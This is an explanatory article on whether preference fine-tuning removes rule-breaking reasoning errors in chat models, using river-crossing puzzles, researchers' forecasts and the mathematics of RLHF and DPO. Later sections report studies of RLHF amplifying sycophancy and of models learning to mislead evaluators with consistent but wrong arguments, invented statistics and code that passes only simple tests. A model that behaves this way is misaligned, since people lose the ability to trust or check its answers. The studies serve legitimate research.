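# Does preference fine-tuning remove constraint-violating reasoning errors in chat models?

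## What are preference fine-tuning and constraint-violating errors?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training chat models, which are language models that answer users in conversation. Developers collect people's judgements of which of several answers is better, then adjust the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. A constraint-violating error is an answer that breaks a rule the question states or plainly requires, such as a puzzle solution that includes a forbidden move or a page-long reply to a request for one sentence. Most people can spot such errors without special knowledge, so training on their judgements seems like it should remove these errors.

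### How a text predictor becomes a chat model

Every chat model begins as a base model, which developers train only to predict text. They take a large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. A base model learns a lot this way, but it responds to a question by continuing the text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a definition of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

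In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) attribute the trouble such models have with complex instructions to their training objective. That objective is to predict the next token of a fixed document, and it includes no term for what a user wants. Making the model bigger does not change the objective.

The standard remedy dates from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors wrote example answers, and the model trained on these, again by predicting the next token, using about 13,000 prompts. SFT teaches a model by imitation what an answer to a question looks like.

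Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts yielded many pairs. The judgements were noisy, with two contractors agreeing on which answer was better about 73% of the time.

People cannot rank every answer that a model produces in training, so Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models to predict which answers people would prefer. A reward model is a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, which should be higher for the answer a rater would prefer. The score covers the whole answer, including its tone, its accuracy and how well it follows instructions. In one check, reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on, and about 70% of the choices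 of other contractors. When the researchers evaluated their finished models, they asked contractors to mark separately whether an answer satisfied the constraints in the instruction, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The model from the SFT stage writes answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's probabilities move away from the SFT model's, which keeps the model from drifting towards odd text that happens to score well. The reward model and this last stage together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference fine-tuning. Lambert says preference fine-tuning differs in kind from SFT because it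 works on whole answers and also shows the model which answers to avoid, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate one given answer token by token.

A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces preferences with a reward based on a program's check of whether the answer is right. Lambert, who worked on the 2024 project that gave RLVR its name, describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. If that is right, preference fine-tuning is not mainly aimed at errors such as breaking a puzzle's rules.

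### A river crossing with the rules changed

In a puzzle more than a thousand years old, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three. If the farmer leaves them together, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage, so the goat has to cross first.

In a modified version of the puzzle, a traveller must ferry a lion, a goat and a cabbage across the river, one at a time, and may not leave the lion alone with the goat or the cabbage. The goat and the cabbage can be left together. The familiar solution takes the goat first, which leaves the lion with the cabbage and breaks a rule on the first crossing. It breaks the same rule again on the sixth, when the traveller rows back alone from the far bank. Taking the cabbage first leaves the lion with the goat, so a valid solution must start with the lion.

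| Crossing | In the boat | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traveller and lion, over | Goat, cabbage | Traveller, lion |
| 2 | Traveller, back | Traveller, goat, cabbage | Lion |
| 3 | Traveller and goat, over | Cabbage | Traveller, lion, goat |
| 4 | Traveller and lion, back | Traveller, lion, cabbage | Goat |
| 5 | Traveller and cabbage, over | Lion | Traveller, goat, cabbage |
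| 6 | Traveller, back | Traveller, lion | Goat, cabbage |
| 7 | Traveller and lion, over | Empty | Everyone |

The goat and the cabbage can swap places in crossings 3 and 5. Otherwise, this is the old solution with the lion in place of the goat, so anyone who knows the old solution only needs to work out from the rules which animal is the problem.

An early user of OpenAI's GPT-4 reported that the model did not manage this. The report appears on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under e0m (2023), *GPT-4*, a link to OpenAI's announcement of the model posted on 14 March 2023. A user named Imnimo described the puzzle there and wrote that GPT-4 had immediately given the standard solution, which takes the goat across first. When Imnimo pointed out the mistake, the model produced exactly the same plan again. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) counts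 GPT-4 among the models that had benefited from RLHF, so it was not a raw text predictor.

### Four kinds of violation

The goat-first plan contains a move that breaks a rule stated explicitly in the question.

An instruction about form governs how an answer looks, whatever its content. Ouyang and colleagues give the example "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." A three-paragraph answer violates this instruction even if every sentence is true and useful, and a program can detect the violation by counting paragraphs.

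Other conditions are unstated, but an answer must still meet them to work. In the same Hacker News discussion, a user called the_af proposed a version of the river puzzle with a cabbage, a vegan wolf and a meat-eating goat. The question doesn't list the forbidden pairs, so a solver has to infer from "vegan" that the wolf is now a danger to the cabbage, and from "meat-eating" that the goat may be a danger to the wolf. An answer that overlooks this misses an unstated condition, as does a plan that loads the cabbage from a bank where it no longer is.

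The remaining kind is an invalid inference, a conclusion that does not follow from what the question or the answer itself has stated. Another user, spotplay, posted a reply from Microsoft's Bing chatbot to a question about the weight of bricks and feathers. The reply began by correctly stating that two pounds of feathers are heavier than one pound of bricks, but it concluded that both weigh one pound. This breaks a requirement implicit in any request for reasoning, that the conclusion must fit the premises.

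A real answer can fit more than one category of error. When the_af tried the vegan wolf puzzle on ChatGPT, the answer included "since the wolf is vegan, it won't eat the cabbage". That inference is invalid, and it also makes the answer miss an unstated requirement. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured such overlap using a different set of categories. A single language model classified twelve models' wrong answers to mathematics problems in eleven languages. Of these wrong answers, 50.1% showed evidence for more than one category. Testing for two of the categories in the reverse order changed the most common kind of failure in eleven of the twelve models.

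Native speakers then reviewed a sample of the same answers. They and the inspector agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932 (kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give). Kappa was 0.093 on whether a wrong answer showed one fault, noticing a necessary detail and then dropping or misusing it. Much of that gap came from the wording of the task. After Beesetty gave the inspector the same instructions as the human reviewers, its agreement with a second round of native speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the 0.659 that the two rounds of humans reached with each other. So the four kinds are usable as long as everyone works from the same definition, but a count of how many answers break some constraint is still more reliable than a count of which kind they break.

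### Slips, consistent failures and factual errors

A constraint violation is different from a factual error. If Tülu 3 had named Al Gore as the president in 2006, its answer would have been false without breaking any rule in the prompt. The goat-first plan does break a rule, though it need not involve any false belief about lions or cabbages, and a reader can reject it using only the question. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure more broadly, as a response that departs significantly from logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness. That definition suits a general survey of failures, but it is too broad for judging whether a kind of training made models keep to rules, because a model can gain knowledge and still break rules as often as before.

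Errors also differ in how often they recur. Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. An occasional slip is an error on a question the model mostly gets right, while a consistent failure recurs on nearly every attempt. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish models that fail a task decisively from models whose performance looks adequate until a small variation in the task disrupts it. A single report is not enough to determine whether an error is occasional or consistent. In the Hacker News discussion, spotplay got the self-contradicting answer about bricks and feathers from Bing, while msikora reported a correct answer to the weighing puzzle from the same chatbot.

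By that standard, the lion report is only suggestive. GPT-4 made its second attempt in the same conversation as the first, with the first plan still in its context. The report shows that a correction did not help, but not how often GPT-4 would have failed from a fresh start.

In replies to Imnimo's comment, mritchie712 wrote that GPT-4 got the puzzle right on the second try, after a hint not to take the goat in the first step. Another user, gniv, replaced the animals with objects of type C, G and L, kept the rules the same, and posted an answer with seven correct crossings, starting with L. Without the familiar names, the model could evidently solve the puzzle, at least on that attempt. This fits a weakness that Song and colleagues describe under the psychological term inhibitory control, in which models often stick to previously learned patterns when the context has changed.

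Even gniv's correct answer had a flaw, part of which a user called dullcrisp noticed. According to the explanation at the end, the plan ensures that C and G are never alone together. That condition comes from the old puzzle, where C and G would be the cabbage and the goat, and is not part of this question. The plan actually leaves C and G alone together while the traveller goes back for L, which the rules allow. So the answer obeyed every rule but still contained an invalid inference, and a rater who checked only the crossings would have passed it.

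One commenter in the discussion, jameshart, did not accept that the goat-first answer was a failure of reasoning. He or she suggested that a typing error is more likely than a deliberately altered puzzle, in which case the standard solution answers the question the user probably meant to ask. This is a fair defence of the first reply but a poor one of the second, which came after Imnimo had pointed out the mistake. Another commenter, BoiledCabbage, admitted to skimming the question, taking it for the usual one, and nearly writing a reply to defend the goat-first answer. People can therefore make the same mistake, although BoiledCabbage noticed it after a second look at the rules.

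Imnimo left open whether a memorised solution was hiding a real ability to reason or whether the apparent reasoning was just memory. The users also disagreed about what the training was for. When gniv asked how to measure three litres with a five-litre jar and a ten-litre jar, which is impossible, the output was a five-step solution presented as successful. PeterisP took this as a sign that GPT models are optimised to generate plausible internet text, not to solve problems. Another user, astrange, objected that the entire point of RLHF was to get models to solve problems and provide answers.

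## Was human feedback expected to remove elementary mistakes?

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to get GPT-3 to do what its users intended. They counted explicit intentions, such as an instruction in the prompt, and implicit ones, such as the wish for a truthful and harmless answer. A Hacker News commenter, astrange, later wrote that the entire point of RLHF was to get models to solve problems, but the researchers had not named sound reasoning as an aim, and few of their prompts seem to have called for it. Of the prompts they used to train the reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for ideas. Their list of uses had no category for mathematics or puzzles.

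People who hoped human feedback would remove elementary mistakes might have meant better instruction-following, fewer false statements or valid reasoning. A model can improve in one of these without improving in the others. For example, a model told to summarise a battle in exactly three sentences can write three sentences but get a date wrong in each.

The hopes were easy to confuse because "hallucination" had more than one meaning at the time. It usually meant a made-up fact that a model presents as true, but some people in the field also used it for other failures, such as not questioning a false assumption.

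### The mistakes OpenAI admitted in 2022

In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that their largest InstructGPT model still made simple mistakes, and they described three.

The first was accepting a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that "some experts" believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supported this, but did not say that eating socks is unnecessary.

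The model also hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode.

The remaining mistake is the closest to a constraint violation. InstructGPT did worse when an instruction had several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble with single constraints that are hard for language models, such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences. The researchers gave no failure rates for any of the three mistakes, and they picked the sock and pumpkin prompts to illustrate the problem.

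They offered explanations for two of the mistakes. They suspected that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the reward model learned to favour hedging, and preference training helped cause the mistake. They attributed the acceptance of false premises to a shortage of training prompts containing them.

The researchers believed that both behaviours could be "dramatically" reduced by adversarial data collection, in which people search for prompts that make a model fail and developers add those cases to the training data. They made no such forecast about failures on prompts with multiple constraints, and they suggested no cause for them. They called fine-tuning with human feedback a promising direction, and their tests had found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3, but they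 did not predict that more feedback would eliminate these failures.

The forecast about false premises covers some reasoning errors, because a puzzle can contain a false premise. The impossible jar question that gniv gave GPT-4 assumed that a method existed, and the model offered one. The forecast doesn't cover the lion puzzle, which has no false premise and is difficult because the solver has to follow the rules.

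### A launch post with two messages

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, except that trainers also wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) advertised that ChatGPT could challenge incorrect premises, and illustrated this with a request for an account of Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT had answered that Columbus came in 2015 and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, then played along by imagining the visit.

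Companies choose flattering examples for a launch, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence that the mistake had become rare. It is better evidence of what OpenAI was trying to fix, which included the tendency to accept false premises that Ouyang and colleagues had hoped to correct.

On truthfulness the post was more mixed. OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs, but warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were incorrect or nonsensical. It gave several reasons why this was hard to fix:

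- Reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" at the time. Nothing in it checked an answer against the facts.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
- Supervised training misled the model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows, while the person writing the example goes by what he or she knows.

These statements are compatible, since a method can reduce errors without being able to eliminate them. But anyone who read only the statement crediting RLHF would have expected more than OpenAI's list of limitations supported. That list had no separate entry for broken rules or invalid inferences, although "nonsensical" answers could include both. OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the question was slightly reworded.

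### Could feedback end hallucination?

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, came closest to promising a fix. He spoke to the journalist Craig Smith shortly before the release of GPT-4, in an interview that HackerNoon published. Smith complained that ChatGPT had credited him with awards he had never won. Sutskever replied that he was "quite hopeful" that simply improving the RLHF step would teach the model not to hallucinate. He then asked whether it would really learn, and answered "let's find out". A little later he said there was "quite a high chance" that this approach would deal with hallucinations completely.

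Sutskever was confident because he thought pretraining and human feedback did different jobs. He held that a base model already knows what it needs to know about the reality behind its text, because predicting text well requires understanding the processes that produced it. In his view, the model still has to learn to produce good output, and human teachers help by signalling, whenever an output is inappropriate or makes no sense, that the model should not do it again.

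If the same theory held for reasoning, GPT-4 would already have had the ability to solve the lion puzzle, and feedback would only have had to bring it out. Sutskever did not claim this. He mentioned outputs that make no sense, which could include a reply that contradicts itself about bricks and feathers, but his forecast was about made-up facts. Towards the end of the exchange, he also left the method open, saying that the human feedback loop "or some other variant" would do the teaching.

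Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed. According to Turing Post, he thought that repeated human feedback alone would not solve hallucination. Smith asked Sutskever about LeCun's view that language models lack an underlying, non-linguistic model of the world. Sutskever answered that text already teaches language models about the world, only more slowly than images would.

In an April 2023 talk, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, gave a more detailed account of how reinforcement learning could help with truthfulness. According to The Decoder, he began by warning that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. Suppose a training example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this fact in its original training, the example teaches it to report what it has learned. But if another example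 pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", and the model has never encountered that answer, the example teaches it to answer without the necessary information. The people who write the examples usually can't tell which behavior they are teaching, because they don't know which facts the model has already learned.

Examples can teach a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit an error, but not when to do so. Schulman thought reinforcement learning could teach this, at least for simple questions, because models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for answering when it knows and for admitting doubt when it doesn't.

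Schulman was less optimistic about long answers, which usually mix true and false claims. A 100-line program, for example, may contain one mistake. A reward model trained on rankings predicts which answer is better but doesn't give a useful signal of how much better. RLHF also depended on human approval, which he described as "what's convincing, what sounds right".

Schulman counted as hallucination both wrong guesses and what he called pattern completion, in which a model fails to express uncertainty, accepts a premise it should question, or continues an earlier mistake. The last of these closely resembles GPT-4 repeating its goat-first plan after Imnimo's correction, so Schulman probably did expect reinforcement learning to help with some errors that look like failures of reasoning. But he listed giving models rules of reasoning as an open problem he wanted to explore. In the abstract of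 another talk that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023), he described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

A year later, Fortune (2024) quoted Raza Habib, founder of the AI company Humanloop, as saying he was optimistic about solving hallucination, though not necessarily because of human feedback. Habib added that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" before developers fine-tune them on human preferences. A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. Habib's remark agrees with Sutskever's idea that the useful knowledge is there before feedback begins, but it also suggests that preference training may damage some of it.

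### Size as the cure

Others expected elementary mistakes to fade mainly because models would get larger, rather than because of human feedback. In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander defended a wager with a reader named Vitor that larger models would soon fix the silly errors of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. His evidence came from language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such systems, had published lists of easy questions that GPT-2 and later GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander tried a sample of them on the newest version of GPT-3 available to him.

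The newer model correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. It scored four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. One of the six was about a dining table too wide to fit through a doorway. The original GPT-3 had proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw, which would not widen the doorway. The newer model took the legs off the table. A sensible answer has to meet the unstated requirement that the table can then fit through the doorway, so the improvement was relevant to constraint violations. Alexander attributed the improvement to the model's size and expected the pattern to continue, with each model's blunders gone within a year or two.

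Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He accepted that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He thought they still lacked any internal model of the world, and that more text only gave them more word sequences to match. His collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had tried only questions that the older models got wrong, so his test could show where the newer model had improved but not where it had got worse. Davis ran the newer model on the full set of questions that he and Marcus had used to test GPT-3, and found fewer wild answers and some new successes, but also some answers that had got worse.

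In a postscript, Marcus identified the newer model as InstructGPT. The largest InstructGPT that Ouyang and colleagues described had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the same as the largest GPT-3. If Marcus was right, and if OpenAI's public version was the same size as the published one, the gain on the six GPT-3 questions came from further training rather than greater size. The comparison with GPT-2 doesn't separate the two effects, because GPT-2 was much smaller and also lacked that training. Alexander, who was arguing for scale, may therefore have gathered some early evidence that human feedback helps.

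Marcus did not think feedback supplied the missing reasoning either. He mentioned reinforcement learning only in passing, as something that kept the system in check. He also described how Davis got GPT-3 to fail on the first try. Davis said a cow had died the day before, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had recently raised GPT-3's scores on some tests. GPT-3 answered that burying the cow would take a few hours and the birth of a new one would take nine months, and concluded that the dead cow would be alive again in nine months. The answer accepts the false premise that a dead cow can come back to life, and its conclusion doesn't follow even from its own steps, because a new calf is a different animal.

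At the end of 2022, Marcus observed in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* that OpenAI frequently retuned ChatGPT on feedback, yet people still kept sending him its blunders. He predicted that GPT-4 would correctly answer many of the specific questions that earlier models had gotten wrong, but would still make "shake-your-head stupid errors" and reason unreliably, especially in longer and more complex cases. He wanted new architectures with explicit knowledge and models of the world built in.

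Marcus had also offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis could find plenty of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he, too, expected them to find many. He claimed only that particular known mistakes would disappear. The two therefore agreed more than their tone suggested, and neither was relying on preference training to make reasoning valid.

In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus judged GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to be only quantitative, and complained that OpenAI had revealed neither the model's size nor its training data. OpenAI did disclose that it had used RLHF. But when an old mistake disappeared, outsiders could not tell whether human feedback had removed it or the base model had improved.

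### A first step, or a vibe check

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, made modest claims for it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, January 2023), he defended that work as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could tackle harder problems. He thought RLHF was valuable for fixing the basic failures widespread in base models, but he also saw a need for research on getting correct answers in areas where human judges can't easily assess the results. In a footnote added much later, he wrote that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a model's behaviour compared with the training that developers would otherwise have used.

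One reader found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, because the reader thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that he had seen only modest differences on similar tasks between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained with supervised methods, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect as RLHF did in ChatGPT. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational form, its ease of access and the public's ignorance of how good the models had already become.

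Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that RLHF might do little to improve good responses but more to prevent bad ones. If so, it could reduce elementary mistakes, but the commenter called the suggestion a "pretty uninformed" guess. The discussion was also mostly about whether a chatbot would embarrass its owner, not whether it could follow the rules of a puzzle.

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI that year, published *RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024). DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, had learned by playing games, with winning as its reward. Karpathy asked readers to imagine training it from human feedback instead, by showing people pairs of board positions, asking which they preferred, and training a reward model on perhaps 100,000 of their choices. The program would have learned to reach positions that people like, which may be losing ones. Karpathy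 called the reward model for chat answers a similar "vibe check", a stand-in for the actual objective of solving problems correctly.

Karpathy still considered RLHF worth doing. Most people find it easier to pick the best of several poems about paperclips than to write a good one, so human judges contribute more by comparing answers than by writing examples. He also thought RLHF could reduce hallucination, provided the reward model is strong enough to detect when the chat model invents something. For problem solving, he put his hopes in rewards that measure success directly, as winning does in Go, but he admitted that nobody knew how to define such a reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. His essay shows what a well-placed critic thought more than a year after GPT-4's release, so it can't count as a forecast from 2022.

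The firmest expectation was that human feedback would make models follow instructions. OpenAI designed its training for this purpose, but its researchers made no forecast about instructions with several constraints. Sutskever saw a high chance that the training would eliminate false statements entirely, while Schulman attached conditions and LeCun rejected the idea. None of these people predicted that preference training would by itself make a model's conclusions follow from its premises or its plans keep to the rules. The clearest statement of anything like that belief is astrange's comment on Hacker News. If a later chat model still takes the goat across first in a river-crossing puzzle, that would count against astrange's view, and perhaps against a generous reading of Sutskever's, but it would not contradict any forecast that OpenAI's researchers made when they introduced the method.

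## How can ratings of answers change a model's reasoning, and when do they fail to?

None of these forecasts included a calculation, but the method is simple enough for one. Raters compare whole answers and don't mark the step where an answer went wrong. Training then makes the answers they prefer more likely, along with whatever reasoning those answers contain. The result depends on how often the model already answers correctly and how reliably raters prefer its correct answers.

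### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the outcomes of pairwise comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out along with the other formulas below. Each answer A has a score r(A), called its reward. The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

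P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. When two answers have equal rewards, raters split evenly between them. When the rewards differ by 0.2, 55% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer, and when they differ by 2.2, 90% do.

The reward model estimates these rewards, which nobody can observe directly. Each comparison contributes a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

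loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.1 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2.2 points above the other, and about 2.3 if it scores it 2.2 points below. When raters split 90 to 10 over the same pair, the average loss is lowest when the majority's choice scores 2.2 points higher, so the reward model learns how one-sided the vote was.

The model learns how consistently raters prefer one answer to another, not how serious an error is. A fatal error that most raters overlook therefore produces a smaller gap between the answers' scores than a trivial flaw that everyone dislikes.

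### From scores to a new model

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model that maximises this quantity:

average reward − β × KL

The second term is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers, where the old probabilities are usually the SFT model's. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows as the model more often gives answers that used to be rare. A large β penalises such changes heavily.

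The best possible solution has an exact form:

new probability of A = old probability of A × exp(r(A)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of old probability × exp(reward/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights the answers that the model could already give, and a smaller β makes differences in reward change their probabilities more.

Computing Z would mean scoring every possible answer, which is impractical, so RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and reward. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sum by solving the same equation for the reward:

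r(A) = β log(new probability of A / old probability of A) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt and share the same Z, so that term cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(new/old for the preferred answer) − β log(new/old for the rejected answer))

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. If both methods worked perfectly on the same comparisons, they would produce the same model.

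### An example with two kinds of answer

Suppose a model solves the lion puzzle on 30% of attempts and gives the goat-first plan on the other 70%. Dividing the formula for the right answer by the formula for the wrong one removes Z and leaves a simple rule:

new odds of a right answer = old odds × (odds that raters prefer the right answer)^(1/β)

A model that is right 30% of the time has odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, of being right. If raters prefer the right answer 90% of the time, their odds are 9 to 1. With β = 1, the model's new odds are nine times the old ones, or about 3.86, so it is right 79% of the time. DPO has the same target. At that target, the right answer is 2.647 times as likely as before and the wrong one 0.294 times as likely, a ratio of 9 to 1.

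With β = 0.1, the rule raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. Odds of 9 to 1 become about 3.5 billion to 1, so the model is almost always right.

| How often raters prefer the right answer | Model right afterwards, β = 1 | Model right afterwards, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | Almost always |
| 55% | 34% | 76% |
| 45% (a confident wrong answer wins 55%) | 26% | 5% |

The last two rows differ by only ten votes in a hundred. With a weak KL penalty, that difference determines whether the model ends up right 75% of the time or 5% of the time.

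This idealised example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the model's answers to one prompt can change without affecting its answers to any other. It also gives all right answers one reward and all wrong answers another. The values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. The figures illustrate how sensitive the outcome is to the ratings, but don't predict the accuracy of any real chat model.

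In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) dropped the assumption that all answers of one kind earn the same reward. They studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but their mathematics applies to any error. Under a strong KL penalty, the error becomes more common if answers containing it earn a higher reward on average. Under a weak penalty, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average.

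Suppose that one answer in a thousand is wrong but unusually persuasive, and that it has a reward of 2, while right answers have a reward of 1 and ordinary wrong answers a reward of 0. Raters then prefer a right answer to an ordinary wrong one 73% of the time, but they prefer the persuasive wrong answer to a right one just as often. If the model is right 30% of the time before training, moderate training on these preferences (β = 1) raises that to 54%, while heavy training on the same preferences (β = 0.1) lowers it to about 1%.

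Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward, and less common on the rest. Selecting replies with a single reward model can therefore reduce an error on most questions and increase it on a large minority.

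### Can raters see the error?

The example depends heavily on how often raters prefer the right answer, which nobody has measured for river-crossing puzzles. The nearest general figure is how often InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other, which Ouyang and colleagues measured at 73%. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77% of the time. If every pair of answers had been equally hard to judge, 73% agreement would mean that each contractor picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time.

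That would be enough to improve the model in the example if the popular answer was right. But agreement doesn't show that an answer is right, because two hurried people can both miss the same broken rule.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined which errors raters penalise. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another group marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less. So did misstating information from the request, which is the error type closest to getting a puzzle's rule wrong in a plan.

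The researchers then prompted models to answer in an assertive or a cautious tone. They checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers underreported both factual errors and misstatements of the request, especially in assertive answers. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

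Tone had no significant effect on how many self-contradictions or breaches of formatting and length requirements the crowdworkers reported. A confident tone may therefore help hide a misread rule, but there is less reason to think it hides a third paragraph when the user asked for two. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation), though Hosking and colleagues could not tell which influenced the other.

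Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. They regard mistakes from haste or inattention as fixable within RLHF, but people's inability to judge difficult work as a fundamental limit. Raters' mistakes on the lion puzzle are the fixable kind, because anyone willing to follow seven crossings can check the answer.

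Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when answers are harder to check. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test it.

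The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who mostly relied on a few simple tests.

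| Source of the reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to the model failing different questions. When the researchers used the same training procedure but rewarded true correctness, the models did become more accurate, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

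Wen and colleagues also read the model's arguments. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong choice. In one case it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong choices were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. These observations come from reading examples, not from a count. Preference training seems to have reduced self-contradiction, an elementary mistake that evaluators could easily see, without making the conclusion any more likely to be right.

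These results apply best to work that a rater cannot fully check in the time available, and less well to short puzzles and plain instructions, where a careful rater should catch the error.

### Can reward models see it?

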